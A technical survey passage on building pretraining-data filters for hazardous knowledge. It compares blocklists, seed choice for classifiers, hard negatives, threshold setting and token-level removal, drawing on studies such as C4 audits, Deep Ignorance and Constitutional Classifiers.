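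Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) applied the same reasoning to a different subject in *Alignment Pretraining*. They wanted to remove most discussion of AI systems from training data to see whether such discussion affects how models behave. They designed their blocklist to catch all 230 of their labelled examples while removing less than a tenth of the data. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, and ordinary terms such as "neural networks" were among the most frequent triggers. A list designed this way can remove harmless computer science, since much of it mentions neural networks. Because the labelled examples guided the design, catching all of them is not evidence that the list would catch every relevant document elsewhere.

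### Counting terms or measuring density

A rule that counts hits flags long documents more readily than short ones. Suppose that harmless biology writing contains one listed term per 2,500 words on average, scattered at random. If $m$ is the number of terms expected in a document of a given length, the chance of finding at least two is

$$1 - e^{-m}(1 + m)$$

The chance of deletion is about 2% for a 500-word page, where $m$ is 0.2, and 59% for a 5,000-word article of the same kind, where $m$ is 2. The filter is far more likely to delete the article, even though it is no more dangerous per page.

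Dividing the number of hits by the document's length removes this effect. Chen and colleagues did this in whichever of their six detectors used the least compute. They compiled a list of named entities (specific named things, as opposed to general vocabulary) connected with CBRN weapons and scored each document by the density of those names. The list also differs from the biology blocklist in purpose. It covers names that warrant extra caution, and the team designed it to catch only some kinds of harm, so they left this detector out of their F1 comparison.

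Chen and colleagues tested a version of their filter in training that removed a document if either the fine-tuned classifier or the named-entity score flagged it. Compared with the classifier alone, this did not consistently improve the trade-off between losing hazardous knowledge and keeping ordinary science. They suggest that the classifier was already catching most of the documents that contain the listed names. That may well be right, but the test could also have missed a benefit. It measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP questions, and removing a few rare documents about particular entities might not change the score on those at all.

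A density score can miss hazardous material in a long document because the surrounding text dilutes it. A 200-word post with two listed names has a density of 1%, while a 10,000-word manual with twenty has a density of 0.2%, even if one page of the manual contains everything the developer wanted to remove. Scoring passages separately would help, but it would also give harmless passages more chances to cross the threshold.

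Developers who filter for offensive language have made similar adjustments. *From Data to Device* (2026), a report on a small German-first language model, describes a filter that measures the proportion of profane words, so that a single swear word doesn't remove a document. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that checks web addresses against several word lists. One match with a stricter list rejects a page, but the "soft" list requires two.

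### The C4 word list

The best-documented blocklist targets offensive words rather than weapons. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a public collection of English web text from April 2019, leaves out every page that contained any entry from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally written to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. A mistaken match there hides only one suggestion, but in a training corpus it removes a whole page.

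Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the corpus without the word list to see what the list had removed. The list had cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of under 8%, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, a loss of 21%. The deleted pages were therefore more than three times as long on average as the surviving ones. This is to be expected when a single listed word is enough to remove a page, because longer pages are more likely to contain one. A developer who reports only the share of documents removed may understate how much text is gone.

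Dodge and colleagues then sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law and politics. The blocklist was especially likely to delete pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

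The list also removed some dialects of English much more often than others. Dodge and colleagues estimated each document's dialect with a model trained on Twitter posts. They found that the list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% in White-aligned English. The model's labels are uncertain for web pages, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. The team recommended against using blocklists to build web corpora.

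A later audit, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), found a different pattern. It applied the same list to web pages from August 2024, sentence by sentence, and counted how many mentions of well-known people were removed. The list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, compared with 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men from post-colonial backgrounds. Part of the gap between women and men may reflect the kind of text such filters target. Across all the audit's word lists and toxicity classifiers combined, the occupation most often removed among Western women was pornographic actor. These results don't contradict the dialect figures, because the audit covers people who are written about, while the dialect figures concern how people write.

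Stranisci and Hardmeier also tried a second list, which other researchers had refined using a collection of hate speech. It removed less than 1% of mentions, and its five most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white". Those phrases presumably got onto the list because they appeared in hateful posts, much as "bioinformatics" appeared in WMDP's papers.

A specialised list has one advantage over a list of swear words because its terms are rarer in everyday language. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) found that training small models with an offensive-word filter lowered their accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 49.0% to 46.2%. The biology blocklist made no noticeable difference to O'Brien and colleagues' models on the same test. The harmless text that a biology list removes is more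 likely to be medical writing or news about a pandemic.

### What strings cannot catch

A blocklist misses text that conveys the targeted knowledge without using a listed term. Suppose the guild of magicians blocks "Pepper's ghost", the traditional name for an illusion that uses an angled sheet of glass. A blog post that explains where to put the glass and the lights, without giving the name, would pass the filter even though it contains everything the guild wants to remove. Ngo and colleagues describe the same problem with hateful pages that avoid the usual slurs. After applying a word list, they used a language model to look for more text to remove, and it found documents the list had missed. However, human reviewers judged only about 9% of the documents it proposed to remove to be harmful.

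A blocklist lacks **new names** coined after it was compiled. If a performer sells the illusion under a new title next year, the guild's list won't contain it. Likewise, a list drawn from WMDP's papers lacks any name that scientists coined after the collection appeared in 2024. Somebody has to keep updating the list, and an update doesn't remove what a model has already learned from documents that an earlier version missed.

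Exact matching misses misspelled terms, and misspellings are more common in training data than one might expect. Dodge and colleagues found that a patent website supplied more text to C4 than any other site, and many older patents are scans that software has converted to text, with spelling errors and missing words. The sample of biology terms also misspells an immune disorder as "haemophagocytic lymphohistocytosis", leaving out one letter, so that entry would not match a page that spells the name correctly. Looser matching catches some misspellings but creates new false positives. One of the lists in *FLUX* matches its entries even inside longer strings of letters, so it can catch harmless words that contain a listed one. A list in English also misses most text in other languages and scripts.

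The hardest problem is that the same phrase can appear in both hazardous and harmless text. *EGS* (2026) compiled a list of 350 high-risk phrases for AI systems used in education. It ranked candidate terms by a risk score, kept the top 5%, and revised the result through expert review and experience in use. "Hate speech" and "commit crimes" scored high, but students also use them in reasonable questions, such as how hate speech differs from free speech. *EGS* removed such phrases or gave them less weight. This prevents the false positives but makes the list less likely to catch harmful requests that use the same words, because only the surrounding text distinguishes the two uses.

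## Choosing the seed documents a classifier learns from

Unlike a blocklist, a classifier can use the text around a phrase. But it learns only from the hazardous and harmless seed documents, not from the hazard definition, so any difference between the two sets of documents can affect its scores, whether or not the definition mentions it.

### Seeds that differ in genre as well as danger

Suppose the guild of magicians collects 1,000 hazardous seeds and 1,000 harmless ones. Members hand over their workshop manuals, so 95% of the hazardous seeds are manuals and 5% are forum posts that reveal how an illusion works. The harmless seeds are 95% forum posts about magic shows and 5% manuals for things like bookcases. The classifier can always recognise a manual by its numbered steps, but it has more trouble recognising that a text reveals an illusion. Suppose the best clue is a pattern of wording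 that occurs in 80% of hazardous texts and 20% of harmless ones, whatever the genre.

A classifier that combines the two clues correctly will give these probabilities that a text is hazardous:

| | Telltale wording present | Telltale wording absent |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 98.7% | 82.6% |
| Forum post | 17.4% | 1.3% |

For a forum post with the telltale wording, for example, the calculation is

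$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 0.174$$

With a threshold of 50%, this classifier removes every manual and keeps every forum post, whatever the wording. It is right 95% of the time on new documents collected in the same way, so the guild would probably be pleased with it. But on the web, it would remove all instructions for assembling bookcases and keep every forum post that reveals how an illusion works.

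The guild can fix this by collecting more forum posts that reveal illusions, and more manuals that are harmless, until manuals make up half of each set. Genre then no longer indicates whether a document is hazardous, so the classifier has to rely on the wording. Its accuracy on test documents drops from 95% to 80%, and it misses a fifth of the hazardous manuals it used to catch, but it now catches 80% of the hazardous forum posts instead of none. Better seeds can lower a classifier's test score, as they do here, because the old score partly measured how well it recognised manuals.

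### What quality filters learned from their seeds

The best measurements of this effect come from quality filters, which developers use to pick out well-written web text for training. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI had described for GPT-3. They trained a classifier to distinguish examples of good text, drawn from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages popular on Reddit, from a random sample of the web. It achieved an F1 score of 90.4% on held-out documents from the two sets.

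The team then ran the classifier on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. Scores were also higher for schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas, but each effect was small. For example, a doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of about one point. All the school and neighbourhood factors together explained only about 14% of the variation between schools.

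Nobody had told the classifier to prefer politics or wealthy neighbourhoods, so it probably learned these preferences from the seeds. In an open copy of the Reddit-based collection, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the largest sources were mostly British and American news organisations. The filter also failed to detect things that people usually mean by quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between its scores for reliable and unreliable news outlets. On 12,100 essays from an English exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did.

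*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI on a classifier that screens requests to chatbots, describes a more extreme case of the guild's problem, with language in place of genre. In an early design, the team had translated only its harmful examples into other languages. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful. The team then translated harmless examples as well.

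### The WMDP papers as seeds

O'Brien and colleagues built their biology classifier from WMDP's 24,453 "forget" papers and 66,360 "retain" papers. Nearly all are scientific articles from PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, so the classifier can't separate the two sets by genre. This is an improvement on the guild's first attempt, but the papers include no examples of the same knowledge in a news story or lecture.

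Keyword exclusion shaped the "retain" set, so the excluded keywords can occur throughout the hazardous papers but hardly ever in the harmless ones. A classifier could separate the two sets very well just by learning those keywords. It would then work much like a blocklist and flag a harmless vaccine paper that named one of the excluded viruses. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP paper doesn't disclose the keywords, so a filter builder can't look up which hard negatives are missing.

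The hazardous papers also don't cover everything that WMDP tests. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on unlearning, took the longer words from each correct answer and searched for them in the "forget" texts. At least one word turned up for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Even these figures overstate the coverage, since many of the words matched by coincidence. The gap matters less for biology, but a developer who used the cybersecurity texts as seeds would start with a collection that omits much of the subject.

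### Three repairs and what they fix

O'Brien and colleagues recognised that a classifier trained on papers might fail on other kinds of text, so they added papers rewritten in other genres by a language model, harmless texts on other subjects, and real web pages labelled by a larger model. The final training set has 198,184 documents, with about 30,000 more for tuning and another 30,000 for testing. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

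| Training documents | Proxy knowledge | Harmless | Share with proxy knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals from the WMDP collections | 15,231 | 59,041 | 21% |
| Rewritten by a language model | 45,801 | 18,575 | 71% |
| Web pages labelled by a language model | 6,485 | 53,051 | 11% |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 | 34% |

A small Llama model rewrote each hazardous paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article, and did the same for a sample of the general biology papers. The team kept all versions of a paper in the same part of the data, so that the classifier was never tested on one version after training on another. The 15,231 hazardous papers and their rewrites together make up 90% of the hazardous training documents. The rewrites give the classifier more genres, but they contain the same knowledge as the papers, so they can't add topics that the papers lack.

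The rewrites may also have given the classifier a new clue to whether a document is hazardous. In the training set, 71% of the rewritten documents are hazardous, compared with 21% of the originals and 11% of the web pages. A classifier could gain some accuracy by learning to recognise the rewriting model's style, or by treating biology exams as suspicious. The counts can't show whether this happened. Rewriting the same share of the harmless papers would have removed the clue, but it would have taken much more computation.

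The harmless examples include texts from outside biology, on economics, physics, chemistry and law, along with WMDP's material on offensive cybersecurity. They make the classifier less likely to treat all technical writing as dangerous, but they don't help it separate hazardous biology from harmless biology, where the difficult decisions are. Labelling cyberattack material as harmless is correct only while the filter covers biology alone. A developer who later added cybersecurity to the hazard definition would have to find and relabel those seeds.

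**Web pages.** Labelling about 75,000 flagged pages with Llama 3.3 70B was probably the most valuable of the three repairs. The model labelled more than 66,000 of these real pages, including those set aside for tuning and testing, as free of proxy knowledge, although each contains at least two blocklist terms. Many are presumably the kind of hard negatives that keyword exclusion had removed from the papers.

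However, the accuracy of the labels depends on the model's judgement. The team chose the prompt by how well its answers matched the labels in the tuning data, so the web labels extend WMDP's way of dividing biology and don't test it against a hazard definition. The blocklist had flagged every web page in the seeds, so they include no hazardous web page that lacks the listed terms. This matters little as long as the classifier judges only flagged pages, as it did in this filter. If a developer ran the same classifier on the whole corpus, it would have to judge kinds of pages that were rare in its training data.

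The web corpus had also been quality-filtered before the team used it. If that filter had biases like those Gururangan's team measured, informal writing was already scarce among the seeds, and the classifier might do worse on a corpus that contains more informal writing.

### Writing seeds from the definition

A developer can have a language model write seeds from the hazard definition instead of adapting an existing collection. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers* for classifiers that check live conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. They started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing forbidden and permitted content. In their chemical weapons example, the forbidden categories concern obtaining and producing restricted chemicals, while the permitted ones include high-school chemistry and the properties of household products.

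A language model that had not been trained to refuse requests then wrote questions covering all the categories, with harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model removed any refusals. The team multiplied the examples by paraphrasing them, translating them and disguising them with known jailbreaks, and used a model to generate further attacks. They also added harmless conversations from other sources so that the classifier would also train on some ordinary use.

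With this method, the labels follow from the written rules. If the developer changes a rule, it can generate new seeds for that rule without searching for documents. It can also generate as many examples of a rare danger as of a common one. The method also makes it easy to add permitted content, which seems to matter a great deal. The first version of the CBRN classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The team later expanded the harmless rules, adjusted the thresholds and varied the examples more, and an improved version for the same subject refused about 1.7%. The harmless rules therefore explain only part of the drop.

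The label on a model-written document is correct only if the model followed its instructions. A model asked for a harmful answer may produce something vague, and one asked for a harmless answer may include a dangerous detail. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a paper on classifying legal messages, describes a stricter procedure in which code first produces the labels from a structured specification and the text is then written to fit them. The team divides its themes, templates and key phrases between training and test data so that the two sets don't share even a paraphrase, and memorising the training phrases therefore doesn't help a classifier on the test.

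The larger worry is that synthetic text differs from the documents the filter will screen. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that generated examples tend to be too clean, with uniform grammar and unusually explicit requests, and that a classifier can learn these traits instead of the policy. Its team had the generator imitate the length and tone of real prompts and use the same style for harmful and harmless examples. They also applied the same disguises, such as role-play or a block of code, to both kinds of example so that the classifier could not use a disguise to predict the label.

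Chen and colleagues may have had the same problem when they compared their detectors. They had no labelled documents, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. It wrote the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and a version without refusal training wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. The two sets therefore differ in who wrote the questions and which version of the model answered them, as well as in how dangerous they are. The best detector on this test, a large model prompted with the constitution, had an F1 score of 0.96, and a small fine-tuned classifier had 0.94.

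The ranking didn't hold on real training data. Adding the prompted model as a second step made the filter worse than the small classifier alone, and the trained model's score on the hazardous questions went up slightly. The team suspects that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, which is plausible. They also suggest that a short prompt may not capture a definition of harm as well as labelled examples do.

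Synthetic seeds can still be useful for filtering real documents. Filtering with the small classifier, which followed the method of Sharma and colleagues, lowered a model's accuracy on the hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (guessing gives 25%) without a significant loss on the harmless tests. In unlearning, *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) compared textbook-style passages written by a language model with WMDP's expert-selected texts and with simpler sets, including one based on keywords. The keyword set gave comparable results for cybersecurity with one model and unlearning method but noticeably worse results for biology with another method, so a set that works in one subject may not work in another.

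The successor to Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), made few changes to the seeds. It replaced the separate checks on questions and answers with a classifier that evaluates each answer together with its question. This was harder to fool, because an answer in coded language can look innocent on its own. The researchers generated the training data as before, and found that a classifier trained on questions worked on whole exchanges without special training.

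They did try changing the labels for a set of probes, which are very small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They replaced the yes-or-no labels with scores from a larger trained classifier, and the two kinds of label worked about equally well. The probes gained nothing from using more than about a quarter of the data, whereas the earlier team's full-sized classifiers had kept improving with more. For future work, Cunningham and colleagues suggest training data closer to real traffic and synthetic examples aimed at the intended boundary.

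### Building hard negatives

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes the most systematic attempt to produce examples at the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. Its constitution has 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful one lists the vocabulary it shares with legitimate uses and the harmless subjects that a classifier is most likely to confuse with it. For arson, these subjects include fire investigation and fire science, which also use words like "accelerant". The generator writes harmful and harmless requests in pairs that share a topic and much of their vocabulary. The harmless request might take a historical, legal or journalistic angle, but must not contain operational detail.

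The idea comes from earlier work on other kinds of text. *HaloGuard 1.0* cites a 2020 experiment in which Kaushik and colleagues edited documents just enough to reverse their labels. Classifiers trained on either the originals or the edited versions failed on the other set, apparently because they had learned features that happened to correlate with the label in their own training set.

Besides close pairs, the training data needs ordinary harmless text, because a classifier trained only on dangerous topics may flag everyday text in an unfamiliar style. The HaloGuard data is therefore 35% harmful requests, 48% harmless requests near a boundary and 17% general harmless ones. The smaller of the two HaloGuard models reached an average F1 score of 90.9% on seven public tests, higher than any other open model in the comparison, including some over thirty times its size. Those models differ in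 many other ways, so we can't tell from this result how much the pairs contributed.

To use this method for a pretraining filter, a developer would have to change how the two halves of a pair differ. HaloGuard's pairs differ mainly in what the user wants, but a document has no user. The obvious alternative is to pair documents that differ in what they disclose. The guild could pair a full description of a cabinet illusion with an article that covers the same cabinet's history but leaves out the mechanism. Both would use the same names and technical terms, so the classifier would have to distinguish them by whether they disclose the mechanism.

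Mistakes in hard negatives are especially harmful. If the "harmless" article includes the mechanism, the classifier learns that a revealed illusion is acceptable, and there may be few similar seeds to correct it. If the article is too general, it is another easy example. The HaloGuard team uses a model to check for both problems. For a real hazard, an expert would need to check at least a sample, because an ordinary labeller can't recognise the one dangerous detail in a technical text.

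### Labelling the documents the classifier finds hardest

Expert time is scarce, and most web pages would add little to a classifier's training. In active learning, the developer trains a first classifier on a small set of seed documents, runs it on unlabelled documents and sends those with the least certain predictions to the labellers. The developer then retrains the classifier with the new labels and repeats the process.

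The guild's first classifier shows why this can work. The documents it scored closest to 50% were manuals without the telltale wording, which scored 82.6%, and forum posts with it, which scored 17.4%. In both groups, the genre suggests one label and the content suggests the other. Labelling a few hundred of these documents and training on them would make the classifier rely less on genre.

O'Brien and colleagues did something similar, although with a blocklist in place of the first classifier and a language model in place of the experts. Of every thousand flagged pages that Llama labelled, about 114 contained proxy knowledge. Since the blocklist flags 8.42% of the corpus, a random sample would have contained only about 10 such pages per thousand, assuming that the list misses very little:

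$$0.0842 \times 114 \approx 9.6$$

Labelling flagged pages produced about twelve times as many hazardous examples as labelling randomly sampled pages would have for the same effort. It also produced harmless examples that a crude tool wrongly flags, which random sampling would rarely have found.

However, a serious weakness of active learning is that it can miss documents the classifier is confidently wrong about. The guild's classifier gives a score of 1.3% to a forum post that reveals an illusion without the telltale wording, so the post never reaches a labeller. A hazardous page in a language or genre missing from the seeds could be overlooked in the same way, round after round. The usual precaution is to label some randomly chosen documents as well, although few of them will be hazardous.

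The documents that a classifier finds hardest are often the ones that the labelling rules leave unclear, so labellers will disagree about them more than usual. A developer should treat a cluster of such disagreements as a reason to revise the rules before training on the labels. Selecting hard documents also means that the labelled set is no longer a fair sample of the corpus, so the classifier's error rate on that set is a poor estimate of its error rate on the whole corpus.

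### Learning from hazardous examples alone

Harmless text is easy to find, but good hard negatives are not, so some methods try to do without labelled harmless examples. One of the detectors that Chen and colleagues tested works by comparing two language models. They trained a copy of an ordinary model further on harmful CBRN documents, and called it a "canary". If $L(d)$ is a model's average error in predicting the next token of document $d$, the document's score is in essence

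$$s(d) = L_{\text{base}}(d) - L_{\text{canary}}(d)$$

A high score means the extra training made the document much easier to predict, which suggests that the document resembles the harmful ones. The team also tried showing a model harmful documents in its prompt instead of training it on them. On the synthetic test, both versions scored below the prompted model and the fine-tuned classifier.

The canary gets better at predicting everything the harmful documents have in common. If they are all journal articles, it will also get better at predicting the standard phrases of a methods section, so harmless articles will score higher. A developer could use labelled harmless articles to teach a classifier to ignore those phrases, but this method has no step for doing this.

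A simpler approach is to use random web pages as the harmless set, much as GPT-3's quality filter was trained to tell good writing from random web pages. Some of the pages will be hazardous and therefore mislabelled, but at a base rate of 0.1%, a sample of 100,000 would contain only about 100 of them, which is unlikely to do much damage. The bigger problem is that hardly any of the other 99,900 discuss dangerous biology or anything close to it. A classifier can separate them from the hazardous seeds just by recognising biology, so training does little to teach it any finer distinction. A few thousand carefully labelled papers from neighbouring fields would probably improve it more than another million random pages.

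## Training a classifier and setting its threshold

Once the seeds are labelled, a developer has to choose what kind of classifier to train on them, and compute limits the choice. The pretraining data in *Deep Ignorance* held about 410 million documents, so a classifier that needed one second per document would take thirteen years to process them on a single machine. The classifiers that use the least compute run on ordinary processors, while those that use the most need a large language model to process every document.

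### Four ways to score a text

The classifier fastText is among the cheapest. Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, trained it on more than a billion words in under ten minutes on a standard processor. It splits a text into words and pairs of neighbouring words, and learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each. To score a text, it averages the vectors of all $N$ items and applies one more layer of learned weights. With only two classes, hazardous and harmless, the calculation simplifies to

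$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i$$

where $p$ is the score and $w_i$ is a single number that depends only on item $i$. A two-class fastText model is therefore a blocklist with graded entries. Every word has a weight, positive or negative, and the score depends on the average.

The pairs capture a little word order. They distinguish a page about "angled glass" from one that mentions a glass of water and an angled roof, but a model with pairs alone can't use longer patterns. To save memory, Joulin and colleagues assigned the pairs to 10 million slots, so unrelated pairs sometimes share a weight. On eight standard datasets, fastText was about as accurate as the neural networks of its day. Several of those tasks were to separate good reviews from bad ones, where single words are often strong clues. Hazardous and harmless papers on one virus share most of their vocabulary,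 so they should be harder to separate this way. Chen and colleagues included a fastText model among their six detectors. It took orders of magnitude less compute to run than their small fine-tuned model, but had a lower F1 score on the synthetic test.

A fine-tuned encoder takes context into account. An encoder is a language model that represents each word using the words on both sides of it, so "virus" gets a different vector in a computing article than in a medical one. If $h(d)$ is the encoder's vector for the whole text $d$, the score is

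$$p(d) = \sigma\big(w \cdot h(d) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Fine-tuning adjusts $w$, $b$ and all the weights inside the encoder. O'Brien and colleagues used ModernBERT-Large, an encoder with 395 million parameters, after two older encoders did worse. They attribute its better performance to its longer context window of 8,192 tokens.

Because fine-tuning can change everything in the encoder, it can also pick up every accidental difference between the seeds. A **probe** is more restricted. The developer leaves the language model as it is and trains only a small scoring rule on its activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. If $x_j$ is the vector of activations at token $j$, the simplest probe averages over the $n$ tokens:

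$$p(d) = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b\right)$$

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes more elaborate probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The best ones performed about as well as a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. That saving depends on the fact that Gemini already computes the activations when it answers a request. A pretraining corpus isn't otherwise run through a finished model, so a developer who wants to filter it with a probe has to pay for that run as well.

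The canary detector that Chen and colleagues tested takes the most compute of the four. Its score is $L_{\text{base}}(d) - L_{\text{canary}}(d)$, the general model's prediction error minus that of the copy trained on harmful documents. The method adapts "holdout loss" from *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022), which subtracts the error of a model trained on a separate holdout set from the error of the model in training to choose examples worth training on. Subtracting corrects for text that is hard for any model to predict. A garbled page, for example, has a high error under both models, so the difference stays small. Chen and colleagues instead treated high-scoring documents as candidates for removal. Both of their models were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which takes too much compute to run over a whole corpus even once.

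### Long documents

ModernBERT-Large can't process a whole book at once, so O'Brien and colleagues split long documents into chunks, scored each chunk, and flagged the whole document if any chunk exceeded the threshold. As a result, one passage that scores above the threshold can remove an entire textbook.

Like counting blocklist terms, this rule flags long documents more often even if they are no more dangerous per page. If a harmless chunk has a chance $f$ of exceeding the threshold, and the chunks are independent, a harmless document of $k$ chunks has a chance of

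$$1-(1-f)^k$$

With $f$ at 1%, the chance of flagging a harmless document is 1% if it has one chunk, 18% if it has twenty and 39% if it has fifty. The real increase is probably smaller, because chunks of the same book resemble one another. It also affects few documents, since the average pretraining document in the study had about 1,200 tokens, well under one chunk. Those affected are mostly books, theses, manuals and very long threads, which also have the most harmless text to lose.

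Averaging the chunk scores would create the opposite problem, the same dilution that affects a density score. Kramár and colleagues faced the same choice when the usual probe designs, trained on short prompts, did poorly on long ones. Probes that averaged over tokens diluted a short attack, and probes that used learned weights for the average raised too many false alarms. Taking the highest-scoring token worked better on long prompts, and so did taking the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, which a single odd word is less likely to trigger. Unlike a monitor of live requests, a filter can also delete only the chunk that exceeds the threshold and keep the rest of the book.

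### What a threshold decides

O'Brien and colleagues set their classifier's threshold at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the data in the annealing stage. They also trained a model on data filtered at 0.5. The last column of this table is calculated from their figures.

| Filter on the annealing data | Documents removed | Share of blocklist hits removed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 9.36% | 100% |
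| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | 4.96% | 53% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 2.02% | 22% |

About 2.6 million documents lie between the two thresholds, so the team would remove them at one setting and keep them at the other under the same definition of proxy knowledge. The threshold sets how much text to remove, and nothing in the definition implies 5%. The same quota would remove 5% of any corpus, even a collection of recipes.

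In the pretraining data, the 0.5 threshold removed 0.94% of documents, or 11.2% of those the blocklist had flagged. Llama 3.3 70B had labelled a similar share of its sample of flagged pages, 11.4%, as proxy knowledge. This suggests that a threshold of 0.5 removes about as many documents as the labels would, and that 0.0105 removes far more. The lower threshold fits the team's stated preference for removing too much. The team's comparison of filters has no results for a model trained on data filtered at 0.5, so it is unclear how much proxy knowledge the extra deletions kept out.

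It is tempting to read a score of 0.0105 as a 1% chance that the document is hazardous. That would be right only if hazardous texts were as common in the corpus as in the training set. Suppose the guild of magicians trains a classifier on equal numbers of hazardous and harmless seeds, then runs it on a corpus with a base rate $b$ of 0.1%. If the texts of each kind otherwise resemble the seeds, the odds that a document with score $p$ is hazardous are

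$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b}{1-b}$$

A score of 0.5 then means a 0.1% chance that the document is hazardous, 0.99 means a 9% chance, and 0.999 means a 50% chance. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.939 for their filter, but this doesn't make it stricter or more lenient than one set at 0.0105, because the two classifiers' scores are on different scales.

If a developer did have true probabilities, it could derive the threshold from the costs of the two errors. Let $C_m$ be the cost of missing a hazardous document and $C_r$ the cost of removing a harmless one. Removal is then worthwhile when

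$$p > \frac{C_r}{C_r + C_m}$$

A threshold of 0.0105 would suit a developer who considers a miss about 94 times as bad as a wrongful removal. Every threshold implies such a ratio, though few developers would be comfortable stating one.

Other teams have set their thresholds differently. Rathi and Radford chose the threshold with the highest F1 score on held-out web pages. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic, which makes sense for a service with many harmless users. Chen and colleagues trained models on data filtered at several thresholds and compared what the models could do. This is the most direct method, since it measures the effect a developer cares about, but it requires pretraining a model for each threshold. It can also make the chosen threshold look better than it is, because developers use the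 same test scores to choose the threshold and to report the result.

A developer can also use two thresholds. Kramár and colleagues built a cascade that uses the probe alone to classify prompts with very low or very high scores and sends the rest to a prompted language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than either tool alone, although the margins of error were wide. A cascade with two thresholds can also remove obvious cases without a second check, which the two-stage version of the *Deep Ignorance* filter can't do because its blocklist only clears documents or passes them on to the classifier.

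### Removing tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford used a classifier that scores each token, with medicine as the stand-in for a dangerous subject. They took their definition of medicine mostly from the topics of three sets of exam questions. The definition includes virology, human physiology and clinical treatment, and excludes psychiatry, epidemiology and pregnancy.

Labels are hard to get because marking millions of words by hand is impractical. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. One language model wrote a short description of each feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B, and another picked out the medical ones. The team then discarded features with unreliable descriptions, which left 600.

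A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it at four or more standard deviations above their average. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that drew any response, so that it would cover the whole of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

Running this procedure on the whole corpus would have cost far too much, so the team applied it to 128,000 documents and trained a cheap probe on 8.2 million of the labelled tokens. The probe runs on top of two small language models trained for the purpose, one processing text left to right and the other right to left, which gives it context from both sides of each token. The final version had an F1 score of 0.894 on test web pages, compared with 0.812 for a probe on ModernBERT-Large, the encoder that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned.

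A classifier for whole documents, built on the same pair of models, scored 0.941 but was a worse filter than the classifier that scored 0.894. The two scores aren't directly comparable because they measure agreement with different labels. The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but the feature-based method labelled only half of the tokens in those documents as medical. Even a classifier that matched every document label would delete the non-medical half. It would also leave medical sentences in documents that are mostly about something else, and only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens.

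Token removal avoids much of that loss because it can keep the biology in a partly medical article. Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models on data with 3% to 50% of the tokens removed. Whenever the two methods made models equally bad at predicting medical text, the models trained with token removal were better at predicting biology.

The experiments included two versions of token removal. In one, the medical words stay in the text as context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces the words, so the model never processes them. The placeholder version had the larger effect. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document removal, the fraction was about 1/30.

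In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ran both methods again on medicine. The table shows how much worse each filtered model was than an unfiltered one at predicting the correct answers to medical and biology questions. The ratios are calculated from their figures.

| Model size (parameters) | Documents removed: medicine / biology | Ratio | Tokens removed: medicine / biology | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
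| 113 million | 1.39 / 0.49 | 2.8 | 2.39 / 0.80 | 3.0 |
| 224 million | 1.24 / 0.30 | 4.1 | 2.47 / 0.61 | 4.0 |
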